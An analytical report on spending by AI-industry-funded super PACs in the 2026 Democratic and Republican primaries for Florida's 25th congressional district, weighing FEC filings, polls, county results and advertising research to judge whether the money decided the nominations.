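Think Big spent nearly the same amount, between $288,000 and $310,000, on each of five of the 16: Moskowitz, Jeremy Moss, Val Hoyle, Yvette Clarke and Marilyn Strickland. That looks like a standard budget for a friendly candidate, set in advance. If so, Think Big probably did not base the amount on the state of Moskowitz's race, although it started spending at about the time Larkin's campaign claimed to be catching up.

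The Public First network's arm for Democratic races, Jobs and Democracy PAC, appears to have stayed out of this one. Transformer's early-August page on FL-25 does not mention it. On 17 August, the day before the vote, Insurance Journal described Public First's part in the district as support for Singer in the Republican primary. Entering the Democratic primary would have been awkward for a network already spending to elect a Republican to the same seat, and Larkin was not an ally on AI, judging by the campaign platform.

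### Why Think Big backed him

Leading the Future does not appear to have publicly explained why it chose Moskowitz. Colton and The Intercept quote nobody from the network. The closest it has come is a statement in Axios' *Scoop* about its endorsements of three other Democrats, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres. In it, co-leader Josh Vlasto said the group wanted a coalition of policymakers "who believe in putting the politics and extremes aside". He said the candidates it supports would work for a national AI framework that creates jobs, "wins the race against China" and protects children and other users.

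Moskowitz fits parts of that description. He had backed a ban on a Chinese AI system on federal devices, he is a centrist, and his opponent was a democratic socialist. There was also a practical reason to help him. He had not signed his colleagues' letter against a moratorium, so he might be open to persuasion, and a group that had helped him through a difficult primary could expect access to him.

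Think Big's reasons for supporting Moskowitz can only be inferred. Citation Needed describes Think Big as a committee that supports "pro-AI Democratic candidates" and opposes those who want stronger oversight. The part about opposing candidates does not apply in FL-25, because reporters did not list AI among Larkin's positions and Think Big spent nothing against him. It is hard to check whether Moskowitz is pro-AI, since he had said so little about how the government should regulate it. He may have told the network more in private.

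Think Big's support for Moskowitz is also weak evidence that he opposed regulation. Leading the Future endorsed Hoyle, Menendez and Torres even though all three had said that AI needs to be regulated, for reasons that included privacy, security, jobs and the environment. At least in public, the group asks its candidates to support federal rules in place of state ones, and a Democrat could do that and still want the federal rules to be strict.

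### The call to disavow Leading the Future

On 15 April 2026, months before Think Big's first reported spending in FL-25, 14 advocacy organisations published a letter asking other Democrats to reject the network's help. They included the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog critical of large technology companies, and the signers worked on children's online safety, disability rights, oversight of technology companies and AI safety. The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026) names five House Democrats whom Leading the Future had recently endorsed: Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam.

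Moskowitz is not among them. His absence is no evidence of how the signers saw him, because the legislature had not yet passed the map that created his new district, and the letter was a response to a particular round of endorsements.

The signers objected mainly to Leading the Future's donors and to preemption. They said the group had received over $50 million from Trump allies at the top of OpenAI, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz, who were profiting from government contracts and from surveillance work for the immigration agency ICE. They said preemption would "ban existing state AI laws" that protect children from dangerous products, protect workers, and stop companies from using AI surveillance to set prices. They also cited polls in which large majorities in both parties worried about AI's effects on young people, jobs and privacy.

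The first objection matters in a Democratic primary regardless of one's views on AI, because a voter who wants to oppose Trump may reasonably object when his supporters pay for a Democrat's ads. The objection is less informative about policy, since some of the same donors' money also went to electing Democrats who would vote against Trump on most things.

The objection about preemption is weaker against a narrow law like the Trahan–Obernolte draft than against a full moratorium. Vlasto gave the network's general defence in a statement to Axios, though he was not replying to the letter. He promised a framework that "protects the safety of kids, users and communities", who are among those the signers said preemption would endanger, but he did not say what protections it would include.

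Of the five members named in the letter, Think Big spent money only on Clarke ($289,695). The others may not have needed help, and an endorsement does not commit a super PAC to buying ads.

### Larkin's case against Moskowitz's donors

Larkin made Moskowitz's donors a central theme of his campaign, though his main ad criticised Elon Musk's donations rather than Think Big's spending. He launched the ad on television and online on Monday 27 July, three weeks before the primary. In it, he says that politicians like Moskowitz "sold us out" for a cheque from "Elon Musk's corporate PAC", as quoted in WLRN's *Democrat Oliver Larkin blasts Rep. Jared Moskowitz's as 'DeSantis Democrat'*. The ad also plays a recording of Moskowitz calling himself a "twice-appointed Ron DeSantis Democrat". Oliver for Congress' press release, *New Florida Campaign Ad Launched by FL-25 Congressional Candidate Larkin*,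 combines the attack on Musk's donations with Larkin's promises of affordable health care and housing.

Larkin makes the case at more length on his website, Oliver for Congress, which lists $1.5 million from pro-Israel groups and corporate PAC money from the sugar, drug and fossil fuel industries, utilities and banks. He also says there that Moskowitz was the first Democrat in Congress to join the caucus supporting DOGE, Musk's project to cut the federal government. The list of industries ends with "and more" and does not mention AI. Larkin's ad probably came out before Think Big had reported any spending on the race, which would explain why the ad doesn't mention it.

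A corporate PAC can give a campaign at most $5,000 per election, and the candidate can refuse or return the money. Moskowitz never received the $309,574 that Think Big, a super PAC, spent supporting him, so he could not have returned it. He could have told voters that he did not want the help, as the April signers asked others to do.

Moskowitz's filing gives some support to Larkin's description of his donors. PACs and similar committees had given him $562,392 by late July, about a fifth of his contributions. That category includes committees with no corporate sponsor, so it overstates the corporate share. Donors whose gifts were too small for the campaign to itemise had given slightly less, $537,494.

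Pro-Israel donors gave Moskowitz at least three times as much as Think Big spent supporting him, by either available figure. The Intercept cites OpenSecrets' total of $953,000 from donors associated with AIPAC, while Larkin's website lists $1.5 million, which may cover more years or more groups. Much of this money comes from individuals, who can earmark a contribution for a candidate and have AIPAC's PAC pass it on. Moskowitz's campaign reported contributions of this kind in July.

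Moskowitz defended AIPAC's support while some other pro-Israel candidates were distancing themselves from the group. In a letter to the South Florida Sun Sentinel declining a joint interview, he also accused Larkin of running against him because of his religion. The Intercept notes that he offered no evidence, and the Sun Sentinel called the charge "demonstrably untrue". Its editorial board, which had endorsed Moskowitz in all his earlier races, wrote that his avoidance of Larkin "shows a lack of respect for voters". His campaign did not respond to The Intercept's interview request, and he does not seem to have commented publicly on Think Big's support.

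Larkin also accused Moskowitz of withdrawing from a candidates' forum on the day the ad came out, and the Republican Party's House campaign committee repeated the charge. The accusation was probably unfair. Corey Shearer, president of the Broward County Democratic Black Caucus, which was one of the forum's two hosts, said that a mix-up between the organisers meant nobody had officially invited Moskowitz.

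### Two campaigns, two polls

Larkin hoped to make up for his lack of money by knocking on doors. His campaign claimed more than 200,000 voter contacts, and he told The Intercept that Moskowitz had television ads and mail but "no ground game to speak of".

A poll for Larkin's campaign seemed to show the plan working. The Center for Strategic Politics conducted it on 5 August and found Moskowitz ahead by only two points, with 22% undecided. If everyone else chose one of the two men, Moskowitz led by roughly 40% to 38%. In May, another of Larkin's pollsters had put him at 7%.

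The Intercept reports that a poll from Moskowitz's campaign had him far ahead, but gives neither its date nor its numbers. Campaigns usually publish the polls that help them, so neither this poll nor Larkin's deserves much trust alone. Colton does not give a sample size for Larkin's poll, and a two-point lead is within the margin of error of almost any survey of a single district. The jump from 7% may be partly real, but different pollsters can get different results from the same voters.

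Larkin's poll was less encouraging for him than its headline result suggested. He led by ten points among people who had not yet voted, but Moskowitz had a strong advantage among those who had. If a quarter of the sample had already voted, for instance, Moskowitz would have needed a lead of about 38 points among them to be two points ahead overall. Larkin's chances therefore depended on turning out people who had told the pollster they would vote but had not yet done so.

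The same poll suggested that his attack on Moskowitz's donors could work. Of those surveyed, 43% said AIPAC's support would make them less likely to vote for a candidate, and 15% said more likely. Colton reports no similar question about AI companies or their super PACs. The poll also came too early to measure the effect of Think Big's advertising, since the committee had probably just begun spending when the interviews took place.

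## Defending Our Values' spending for Scott Singer and against Dan Franzese

Defending Our Values, the Public First network's super PAC for Republican races, spent $857,426 supporting Scott Singer and $740,265 opposing Dan Franzese in the Republican primary, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*, which totals the committee's FEC reports through 1 December. The combined amount, almost $1.6 million, is a fifth of what the committee spent on candidates nationwide and more than it spent on any other race. Think Big, part of the rival network, spent $310,000 in the Democratic primary.

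WPLG's *Republican primary* (2026) reported that Singer's campaign had taken in $1.99 million by the end of June, more than any other Republican's in the district. The super PAC spent about 80% as much, nearly all of it within two weeks.

Singer had four opponents: Franzese, George Moraitis, Joe Kaufman and Raven Harrison. The five had a heated debate at a state party event in Hollywood, Florida, on 27 June. Florida's primaries have no runoff, so one of them could win the nomination with far less than half the vote.

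### The July programme and the choice of Singer

News reports disagree about which part of the Public First network was behind its $15 million July programme for Republicans. The Washington Examiner credits Public First Action, the non-profit, and Fox News credits Defending Our Values. The Examiner's version fits the super PAC's accounts better, because Defending Our Values raised only $8.41 million from its founding to the end of September 2026, too little to have paid for the programme itself. If the network spent $15 million, most of it must have come directly from the non-profit.

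The other House candidate Fox News named with Singer on 20 July was Rhett Marques, who was running in Alabama's 2nd district. Its unnamed source said the committee wanted to preserve the Republican majority and expected both men to stand out in Congress. Fox News also summarised the committee's general argument that conservatives, not Silicon Valley executives, should take the lead in shaping AI policy.

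The goal of a Republican majority explains the committee's choice of district better than its choice of candidate. Keeping FL-25 Republican is a reason to help whoever wins the nomination. It justifies spending against another Republican in the August primary only if Singer was more likely than his rivals to beat Moskowitz in November. The committee may well have thought he was, but Fox News' source is not known to have said so. Only the network's Republican arm has this goal, since the network also pays for ads supporting Democrats.

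The committee had been spending on elections for months before the two endorsements, which Fox News called its "first campaign investments". They were the first under the July programme. The committee registered with the FEC in November 2025, according to Citation Needed. Before the Texas primary in March, it spent almost $480,000 on Carlos De La Cruz and about $234,000 on Alexandra Mealer, the Texas Tribune reported. In June it spent nearly $880,000 in a single week on ads for Celeste Maloy, a Utah congresswoman, according to Deseret News (2026). Defending Our Values PAC (2026) reported spending $4.87 million for the year by 3 June, more than it spent in the rest of the campaign.

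The committee's earlier choices are also a reason not to infer Singer's views on AI from its support. De La Cruz called for tighter export controls on chips and better security at AI labs, both of which Public First supports. Mealer's position was closer to Leading the Future's. She told the Texas Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and hoped to help write Trump's AI framework into law. That framework calls for Congress to override state AI laws considered too burdensome, the kind of preemption that Public First opposes.

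Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the same newspaper that the AI groups were supporting people who already agreed with them. "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits," he said. That may describe the choice of Singer, but voters could not check this because Singer had said nothing in public about AI regulation. Chris Stewart, who leads Defending Our Values, gave a policy reason for supporting Donalds, telling Insurance Journal that Donalds had been "unequivocal" that states should have a role in protecting children from AI. Nobody at the committee appears to have made a similar public statement about Singer.

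### What the committee reported, and when

Defending Our Values sent its first mailers for Singer on 22 July, two days after the Fox News story, and its first against Franzese on 25 July. The table lists the committee's spending in FL-25 in the order the committee reported it to the FEC. Each report includes a running total for the race, so the difference between two totals is the amount the committee reported in between.

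| Reported to the FEC | Amount | Purpose | Medium | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | $23,873 | For Singer | Mail | $23,873 |
| 27 July | $8,780 | Half for Singer, half against Franzese | Mail | $32,654 |
| Other reports, 27 July to 5 August | $1,481,509 | For Singer and against Franzese | Probably mostly television and digital | $1,514,162 |
| 5 August | $24,590 | Half for Singer, half against Franzese | Mail | $1,538,752 |
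| After 5 August | $58,939 | For Singer and against Franzese | Unclear | $1,597,691 |

More than 90% of the money is in the third row. Defending Our Values PAC reported spending a total of less than $33,000 on the race in its filing of 27 July. It reported a total of more than $1.5 million in its filing of 5 August (Defending Our Values PAC, 2026). Early voting had begun by 4 August, so the committee bought most of its advertising at about the time voting started.

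The three itemised mailings cost $57,243, less than 4% of the final total. Transformer's totals do not separate television, digital ads and mail, so it is uncertain how the rest was split. It is very unlikely to have been mostly mail, because at the price of the August mailing, $1.48 million would have paid for about 60 more mailings in little over a week. Spending that large and that fast usually goes to television and digital ads.

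On the evening of 24 July, Defending Our Values PAC reported paying a Virginia company, Total Video Placements, $148,575 for television time and $80,000 for digital ads, both for Marques in Alabama. The PAC filed its first report on FL-25 two minutes later, so this spending is easy to assign to the wrong race, but none of the $228,575 belongs in Singer's total.

Transformer's early August figures, $764,854 for Singer and $715,675 against Franzese, are lower than its December figures because the committee had not finished spending. The amount for Singer later rose by $92,572 and the amount against Franzese by $24,590. The second increase is, to the dollar, twice the $12,294.80 that the committee assigned to opposing Franzese in its 5 August report, so the committee probably sent two more mailings after the early August count and assigned that amount from each to opposing him. If it again assigned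 an equal share to supporting Singer, the two mailings also account for $24,590 of the increase for Singer.

That leaves about $68,000 of later spending that helped Singer without attacking Franzese. Some of it may have been spent in the autumn, since the December figures do not separate the primary from the general election.

American Mission, Leading the Future's arm for Republican races, seems to have spent nothing in the district. Transformer's early-August page for Florida lists no federal spending by the group there. The page doesn't cover the last two weeks of the primary, but on 17 August, the day before the vote, Insurance Journal described Leading the Future's part in FL-25 as support for Moskowitz only. The network was already spending to keep a Democrat in the seat, so it had little reason to help a Republican win the nomination.

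### Where the July and August money came from

The committee held nearly $315,000 on 30 June, according to Axios, and by 5 August it had reported spending $1.54 million in FL-25. It therefore needed at least $1.2 million in new money for this race, and more for Marques in Alabama.

Nearly all of that must have come from Public First Action, the network's non-profit. Transformer lists two sums from what appears to be the same organisation, $4.87 million from "Public First Action" and $3.07 million from "Public First Action, Inc". It does not date the transfers, but Defending Our Values PAC's own accounts show that it had received $5.33 million in 2026 by 3 June. The $4.87 million and the gifts of every other listed donor add up to almost exactly that amount, so the $3.07 million arrived after that date.

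Some of the money probably came in June, because the committee had only $484,000 left on 3 June and was still campaigning for Maloy in Utah. The rest was available for Florida and Alabama. The committee spent about $2.56 million on those two races combined.

Public First Action, whose donors are mostly anonymous, supplied almost all the money for the ads that Republican voters saw in late July and August. No other known donor could have paid for them. The network's bipartisan super PAC, Public First (2026), had $493,550 at the end of June, less than a third of what Defending Our Values spent in FL-25, and its only listed gift to Defending Our Values was $300,000 early in the year. The named individuals gave $161,000 in total.

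### What the ads contained

Much less is known about the content of the ads than about their cost. FEC reports list an ad's cost, the company paid and the candidate concerned, but do not include the ad itself. Insurance Journal reported the committee's support for Singer without quoting any of its advertising. The committee's mailers in FL-25 went through Cattle Gap Communications, a firm with a Tallahassee address.

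On 27 July, Defending Our Values reported spending $4,390.20 for Singer and $4,390.20 against Franzese, on the same day and with the same firm. On 5 August the two amounts were again identical. Each pair was most likely a single mailer comparing the two men, with the cost split evenly between supporting Singer and opposing Franzese.

The larger purchases may have worked the same way. In Transformer's early-August figures, the amounts for Singer and against Franzese differ by only $49,000 out of almost $1.5 million, and nearly half of that difference is the first mailing, which was for Singer alone. Either comparative ads or separate ads with equal budgets would produce this pattern.

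It is unclear whether any of the ads mentioned AI, and the network's other advertising is mixed evidence. AI-funded super PACs mostly left AI out of their ads elsewhere, but Public First Action's ad for Donalds, which ran in Florida in the same weeks, mentioned it. Singer, unlike Donalds, had no record on AI for an ad to praise, so the ads in FL-25 were more likely to be about the subjects the two candidates were already attacking each other on.

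### Singer and Franzese on each other

One of those subjects was where Franzese lived. In early August Singer pointed out on local radio that Franzese did not live in the district. Franzese said that the law did not require him to. "I live a few miles away from the border of the district", he said in WJNO's *Congressional District 25's Five Republican Candidates Face Off* (2026), adding that it had "truly not been an issue with a single voter". He was right about the law, since the US Constitution requires members of the House to live in their state but not in their district.

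Franzese also blamed the redistricting, saying that the state had drawn the lines "only two months ago". DeSantis had signed the map three months earlier, not two, but the general point was fair, since the new lines had left Moskowitz's home outside the district too.

Singer also attacked Franzese for having moved to Florida from New York. As mayor of Boca Raton, Singer had spent nearly $100,000 of public money on ads in New York City inviting businesses and unhappy residents to move to his town. He ran them in 2025, after the socialist Zohran Mamdani won New York's Democratic mayoral primary, according to the Washington Examiner's *A Florida House candidate used taxpayer money* (2026). The ads made his attack on Franzese awkward, although a mayor can welcome newcomers and still think that a congressman should have local roots.

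Franzese called Singer "left leaning", based on endorsements that were several years old. Lois Frankel, the congresswoman who beat Franzese in 2024, was one of the two Democrats who endorsed Singer for mayor in 2018. Singer told Manjarres that he had never endorsed her, and that she had probably supported him because one of his opponents had once run against her for mayor of West Palm Beach. Also in 2018, Emgage PAC, a progressive committee, listed Singer among its endorsed candidates. His campaign said it did so without his knowledge.

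Republicans had also accused Singer of endorsing Andy Thomson, a Democrat, for the state legislature in 2022. "I never endorsed Andy Thomson," he replied. He said he had only remarked that Thomson knew the community and had served Boca Raton well. According to Singer, Thomson used the comment in a press release months later.

Singer countered with his record as mayor, including what he said were seven consecutive tax cuts and a 25% fall in crime. Franzese ran on what he called his "Triple-A" platform of affordability, accountability and America First. None of these arguments involved AI. Franzese's known replies are to Singer, and he does not appear to have publicly responded to Defending Our Values or made its funding an issue. Larkin, by comparison, had built much of his Democratic campaign around his opponent's donors.

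### Endorsements

Much of the party's local leadership supported Singer. Carlos Gimenez, a Republican congressman from Miami, endorsed him in May. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, endorsed him in June and praised him for lowering taxes, supporting small businesses and backing the police. *James Uthmeier Endorses Scott Singer in CD 25 Bid* (Costeines, 2026) also lists eight mayors among his supporters, most of them from coastal towns.

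These endorsements came before the committee spent anything in the district. Singer already had more money and more prominent supporters than his rivals when Defending Our Values chose him.

Trump's endorsement was the most valuable one in a Republican primary, but he does not appear to have endorsed anyone in FL-25 before the vote. Franzese's website nevertheless used the headline *Trump-backed conservative Dan Franzese launches 'America First' bid* (Dan Franzese for Congress). "Trump-backed" presumably refers to Trump's endorsement of him in 2024, in another district. A voter who did not know this could easily have concluded that Trump had endorsed him again. WLRN's *Trump endorses Republican candidate Scott Singer in competitive congressional race* (2026) reported that Trump endorsed Singer on 1 September, two weeks after the primary.

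### Why Franzese and not Moraitis

Attacking another Republican was unusual for Defending Our Values. According to Transformer, the committee spent money on ten candidates in 2026 and opposed only two of them, Franzese and Briscoe Cain of Texas. It spent $98,042 against Cain, and the remaining 88% of its spending against candidates targeted Franzese. It does not seem to have publicly explained why it singled him out.

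In the spring, Moraitis would have looked like a more obvious target than Franzese. Manjarres wrote in April that Moraitis and Singer were the leading candidates for the old 23rd district and described both as "somewhat centrist". Moraitis had been in that race the longest and had raised $698,355, about half as much as Singer. Franzese entered the contest only after the redistricting.

On 7 August, however, the Washington Examiner described Singer and Franzese as the two men battling for the nomination, and Singer was directing his own attacks at Franzese. This is the best available evidence that Singer's supporters considered Franzese the main threat, but it is not conclusive. Defending Our Values had already reported almost all of its spending by then, and its ads may have helped to make the primary look like a two-man race.

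If the committee did see Franzese as Singer's closest rival, the voting rules explain why it did not attack the others. In a plurality primary, the leading candidate benefits when several weaker opponents divide the remaining votes. Attacking Moraitis could have sent some of his supporters to Franzese, while every vote Franzese lost, even to Moraitis or Kaufman, made it easier for Singer to finish first. The committee could have learned from private polling who was in second place.

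It may also have thought that Franzese would lose to Moskowitz. Singer, a former mayor with a history of Democratic support, could expect to win over some of the district's independents, while Franzese was presenting himself as a "100 percent" supporter of Trump. But Franzese had won 45% of the vote in 2024 in what WJNO called a "deep blue" district, and he said that some Republican leaders had asked him to run again because of that result.

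The idea that the committee opposed Franzese over AI has the least support. He has no known position on preemption, chip exports or child safety online that would have made him a worse choice than Singer for a group that wants stronger rules. He could have given the network an unwelcome answer in private, or declined to answer, but no public record shows that he did either or that Moraitis gave a better answer.

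## The primary results and what the money can be shown to have done

Both candidates backed by the AI networks won their primaries on 18 August, but by very different margins. Scott Singer won the Republican primary with 31.4% of the vote, 1,512 votes ahead of George Moraitis (Florida Department of State, 2026). Jared Moskowitz beat Oliver Larkin in the Democratic primary by 28,330 votes to 16,301, or 63.5% to 36.5%, in the department's official count.

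Defending Our Values spent almost $1.6 million on the Republican primary. Singer's margin was small enough that this money could have decided the result, but nobody can show that it did. Think Big's $310,000 very probably did not decide the Democratic primary.

### The Republican vote by county

The state publishes separate figures for Broward County, in the middle of the district. Subtracting them from the totals gives the combined vote in Palm Beach County to the north and Miami-Dade to the south.

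| Candidate | Whole district | Broward | Palm Beach and Miami-Dade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Singer | 11,896 (31.4%) | 3,971 (25.5%) | 7,925 (35.5%) |
| George Moraitis | 10,384 (27.4%) | 5,854 (37.5%) | 4,530 (20.3%) |
| Dan Franzese | 9,711 (25.6%) | 3,479 (22.3%) | 6,232 (28.0%) |
| Joe Kaufman | 4,701 (12.4%) | 1,764 (11.3%) | 2,937 (13.2%) |
| Raven Harrison | 1,193 (3.1%) | 522 (3.3%) | 671 (3.0%) |
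| Total | 37,885 | 15,590 | 22,295 |

Moraitis won Broward by 1,883 votes and lost the rest of the district to Singer by 3,395. Local ties probably explain much of this split. Moraitis had represented part of Broward in the state legislature, and Singer had been mayor of Boca Raton, in Palm Beach County.

Defending Our Values attacked Franzese, who finished third, but not Moraitis, who came closest to beating the candidate it backed. The county figures can't show where the ads worked, because the committee's spending reports don't list which parts of the district received them.

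### How many voters the ads needed to move

The committee spent about $42 for every Republican ballot cast, or $134 for every vote Singer received. (Leaving out the roughly $68,000 it may have spent in the autumn lowers the first figure to about $40.) These are large sums for a House primary with fewer than 38,000 voters, but they measure how heavily the committee advertised, not whether the ads changed anyone's mind.

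If 756 of Singer's voters, 2% of everyone who voted, had chosen Moraitis instead, the two would have tied, because each switch narrows the gap by two votes. The table uses the official result to calculate how many votes the ads must have moved to have won Singer the nomination.

| What the ads did | Voters needed | Share of ballots | Winner without the ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved voters from Moraitis to Singer | 757 | 2.0% | Moraitis |
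| Moved voters from Franzese to Singer | 1,093 | 2.9% | Franzese |
| Moved voters from Franzese, half to Singer and half to Moraitis | 1,458 | 3.8% | Franzese |
| Brought out Singer supporters who would have stayed at home | 1,513 | 4.0% | Moraitis |
| Moved voters from Franzese to Moraitis only | 2,186 | 5.8% | Franzese |

Much of the advertising seems to have set Singer against Franzese, so the second and third rows are probably the most realistic. The committee spent about $1,460 for each of the 1,093 voters in the second row. That much advertising could plausibly have swayed 3% of Republicans.

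The last row follows from the plurality rule. Attacks that sent every wavering Franzese supporter to Moraitis could still have saved Singer, as long as Franzese would otherwise have finished first. The attacks were also risky, because if another 1,513 Franzese voters had gone to Moraitis, he would have been the nominee and Defending Our Values would have helped to fund his win.

This shows only that the ads could have been decisive. Singer had other advantages. His campaign had spent $1.78 million by 29 July, which was more than the super PAC spent in the whole race, and Moraitis's had spent $660,000. He also had the state attorney general's endorsement and a following in his home town. In a contest this close, several of these advantages may each have been worth 2% of the vote. Kaufman, who stayed in the race and received 4,701 votes, may have made as large a difference.

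Isolating the effect of the ads would have required comparing similar voters who did and did not receive them. The committee could have done this cheaply by leaving a random tenth of households off its mailing list and polling both groups afterwards. There is no sign that it or anyone else did.

### Two polls from the weeks of the advertising

Two Republican firms polled the primary while the committee was buying most of its ads, and they disagree about what was happening.

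McLaughlin & Associates interviewed 300 likely voters on 1 and 2 August and found Franzese first with 28%, Moraitis second with 23% and Singer third with 19%. Another 21% were undecided. On election day, Singer finished 12 points above his share in that poll and Moraitis finished four above. Franzese finished two points below, even though about a fifth of voters had still been undecided, and this is about the best evidence there is that the attacks worked.

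A poll by 1892 Polling from 28 to 31 July had Singer ahead with 21%, Franzese on 14% and Moraitis on 13%, with 42% undecided. Between that poll and the primary, Franzese gained almost 12 points while he was under attack, slightly more than Singer did, and Moraitis gained 14.

Both polls came from partisan firms, and McLaughlin's had a margin of error of nearly six points. Their starting points are too far apart to support any estimate of the ads' effect.

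An earlier McLaughlin poll, from June, is more useful for explaining the choice of target. It had Singer at 25%, Franzese at 19% and Moraitis at only 9%. If the committee saw numbers like those when it planned its spending, Franzese was the obvious threat, and the committee did not foresee how strongly Moraitis would finish.

### The Democratic margin

Moskowitz won by 12,029 votes. Think Big's advertising changed the result only if it won over at least 6,015 people who would otherwise have voted for Larkin, or 13.5% of everyone who voted. The committee spent $6.94 per ballot, a sixth of what Defending Our Values spent per ballot on the Republican side. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives a lower total for Think Big of $259,574, or $5.82 per ballot.

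Moskowitz also appears to have been far ahead before Think Big's first reported spending. A Beacon Insights poll of 22 July had him leading by 56% to 20%, and the firm had found leads of more than 30 points in May and June. Larkin then did better than those polls suggested, so if the late advertising helped Moskowitz, something else more than offset it.

The only evidence that Think Big's ads helped Moskowitz is a poll for Larkin's campaign on 5 August, which had Moskowitz ahead by 40% to 38%. Even if the remaining 22% had all chosen Moskowitz, he would have finished on 62%, slightly below his actual share. It is much more likely that a small poll for one side, with 403 respondents, was wrong about how close the race was than that the ads won over the undecided voters and a few of Larkin's.

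People who explained the result at the time pointed to the voters. Jewish Insider's *Florida voters reject political extremes* (2026) attributed the result to an "older, moderate and notably Jewish electorate" that was unusually hostile to anti-Israel candidates. In a statement quoted by WLRN's *Rep. Moskowitz fends off progressive challenger in FL-25 Democratic primary contest*, Moskowitz said voters had chosen his "independent-minded approach".

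The first explanation works better for the district than for Florida as a whole. On the same day, Angie Nixon, whom the Democratic Socialists of America also backed, won the statewide Democratic primary for the US Senate with 56% of the vote. Adair, Bedell and colleagues (2026), in *Becker Spotlight*, called her win a "monumental progressive upset". Florida's Democrats were willing to nominate a socialist, but those in FL-25 had a sitting congressman to vote for and were much more likely than Democrats elsewhere in the state to care about his support for Israel.

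### What experiments have found about political advertising

Political scientists have measured the effects of campaign advertising many times and mostly found small ones. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. These experiments compared voters randomly chosen for campaign contact with voters who were not chosen. The average effect on which candidate people chose in general elections was zero.

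Kalla and Broockman found, however, that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot-measure contests, where party labels don't settle the matter. Voters in a party primary often know little about the candidates, so a mailer or a television ad may be most of what they learn. Both AI networks did most of their FL-25 spending during the primary, when advertising is most likely to work.

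The effects of ads may not last. In 2006 Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let researchers randomise the timing and volume of about $2 million of television and radio ads across Texas. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) found that a week of heavy advertising raised Perry's support by roughly five points, but most of the gain had disappeared a week later. Half that effect would have been enough to matter in Singer's race if it reached people just before they voted. Defending Our Values timed its ads well by this measure, buying them as early voting was starting.

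A larger set of experiments points to smaller effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments in which 34,000 people were shown 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an ad moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points. The effects were about as small during the primaries as in the general election, which is some reason to doubt that primary voters are especially easy to persuade. In Singer's primary, 0.7% of the electorate was 265 people, too few to change the winner. But the ads in the experiments were about some of the most famous people in the country, and few Republicans in FL-25 can have had equally firm opinions about Dan Franzese.

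*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) supports that distinction. It found that ads had much larger effects in contests for lower offices than in presidential ones. The study covered elections from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets, which saw different amounts of advertising.

An Italian experiment is directly relevant to the attacks on Franzese. *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, 2023) describes a mayoral race with three main candidates, in which one campaign attacked another in some areas but not in others. The attacks did not reduce the target's vote, but they reduced the attacker's and increased that of the third candidate, who had not taken part. In FL-25, Moraitis was in a similar position to the third candidate, and he finished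 well above his level in the summer polls.

One difference is that Singer's allies did much of the attacking for him. Brooks and Murov (2012) found in *Assessing Accountability in a Post-Citizens United Era* that people punished a candidate less for an attack ad when an unfamiliar independent group had paid for it. "Defending Our Values" would have been unfamiliar to almost every voter who saw its name on a mailer. But Singer was also attacking Franzese, so he may not have escaped the blame entirely.

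Given these experiments, it is plausible that Defending Our Values had an effect of two or three points, and very hard to believe that Think Big had an effect of more than 13. However, none of the experiments took place in a five-way congressional primary with a super PAC spending $42 per ballot.

### What the networks claimed

Neither network appears to have publicly claimed credit for the nominations in FL-25. Their statements about other contests show how they talk about results.

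Leading the Future's most expensive fight was the June primary in New York, where it opposed Alex Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher. Asked about the result, co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, took this as an admission, telling Axios, "I think they know they were not responsible for it."

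Calvin's own theory was that a backlash against the super PAC had lifted Bores from single digits in the polls to within a few thousand votes of winning. That theory is no better established than the claim he was mocking. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and that advertising could also explain why a little-known candidate rose in the polls.

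Public First made a bolder claim after the November elections, calling them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its evidence was weak. Sataua found that most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, including Singer, whom Public First had supported. Since candidates backed by both sides lost, the more likely explanation is that Republicans did badly overall.

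Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A run of defeats doesn't prove that, because the candidates might have lost by more without the money.

Journalists sometimes credit the networks with effects the networks have not claimed. The Texas Tribune wrote that American Mission had aired about $372,000 of advertising for Chris Gober in a Texas congressional primary, "helping him win the nomination". The ads may have helped, but his win does not show that they did, since he might have won without them.

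### Why a win rate is poor evidence of influence

Political groups like to advertise the share of their candidates who won, but that share depends heavily on whom they support. A super PAC that backs 20 incumbents, each with a 95% chance of re-election, can expect 19 of them to win even if it never airs an ad.

Many of the AI networks' races were easy to win. Sledge, using FEC records and independent race ratings, found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future's general-election money went mostly to safe seats. Spending there can make sense because a congressman in a safe seat will be in office for years and may remember who helped. But victories in easy races provide almost no evidence about whether the ads won votes.

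Economists have long had the same difficulty measuring the effect of campaign money in general, because donors prefer likely winners and strong candidates raise more. Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House*, partly avoided this problem by studying pairs of candidates who faced each other more than once, since their personal qualities stayed much the same while their budgets changed. He found that an extra $100,000 in spending, in 1990 dollars, raised a candidate's vote share by less than a third of a percentage point.

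Leading the Future can count Bores's defeat as a success, but Lasher, who beat him, had co-sponsored the same New York AI safety bill and supported a moratorium on building data centres. On paper, the network spent over $8 million to replace one advocate of stricter AI rules with another. The spending may still have frightened other politicians, which was part of the Fairshake model, though Axios saw no sign in that week's results that challenging the industry was politically toxic.

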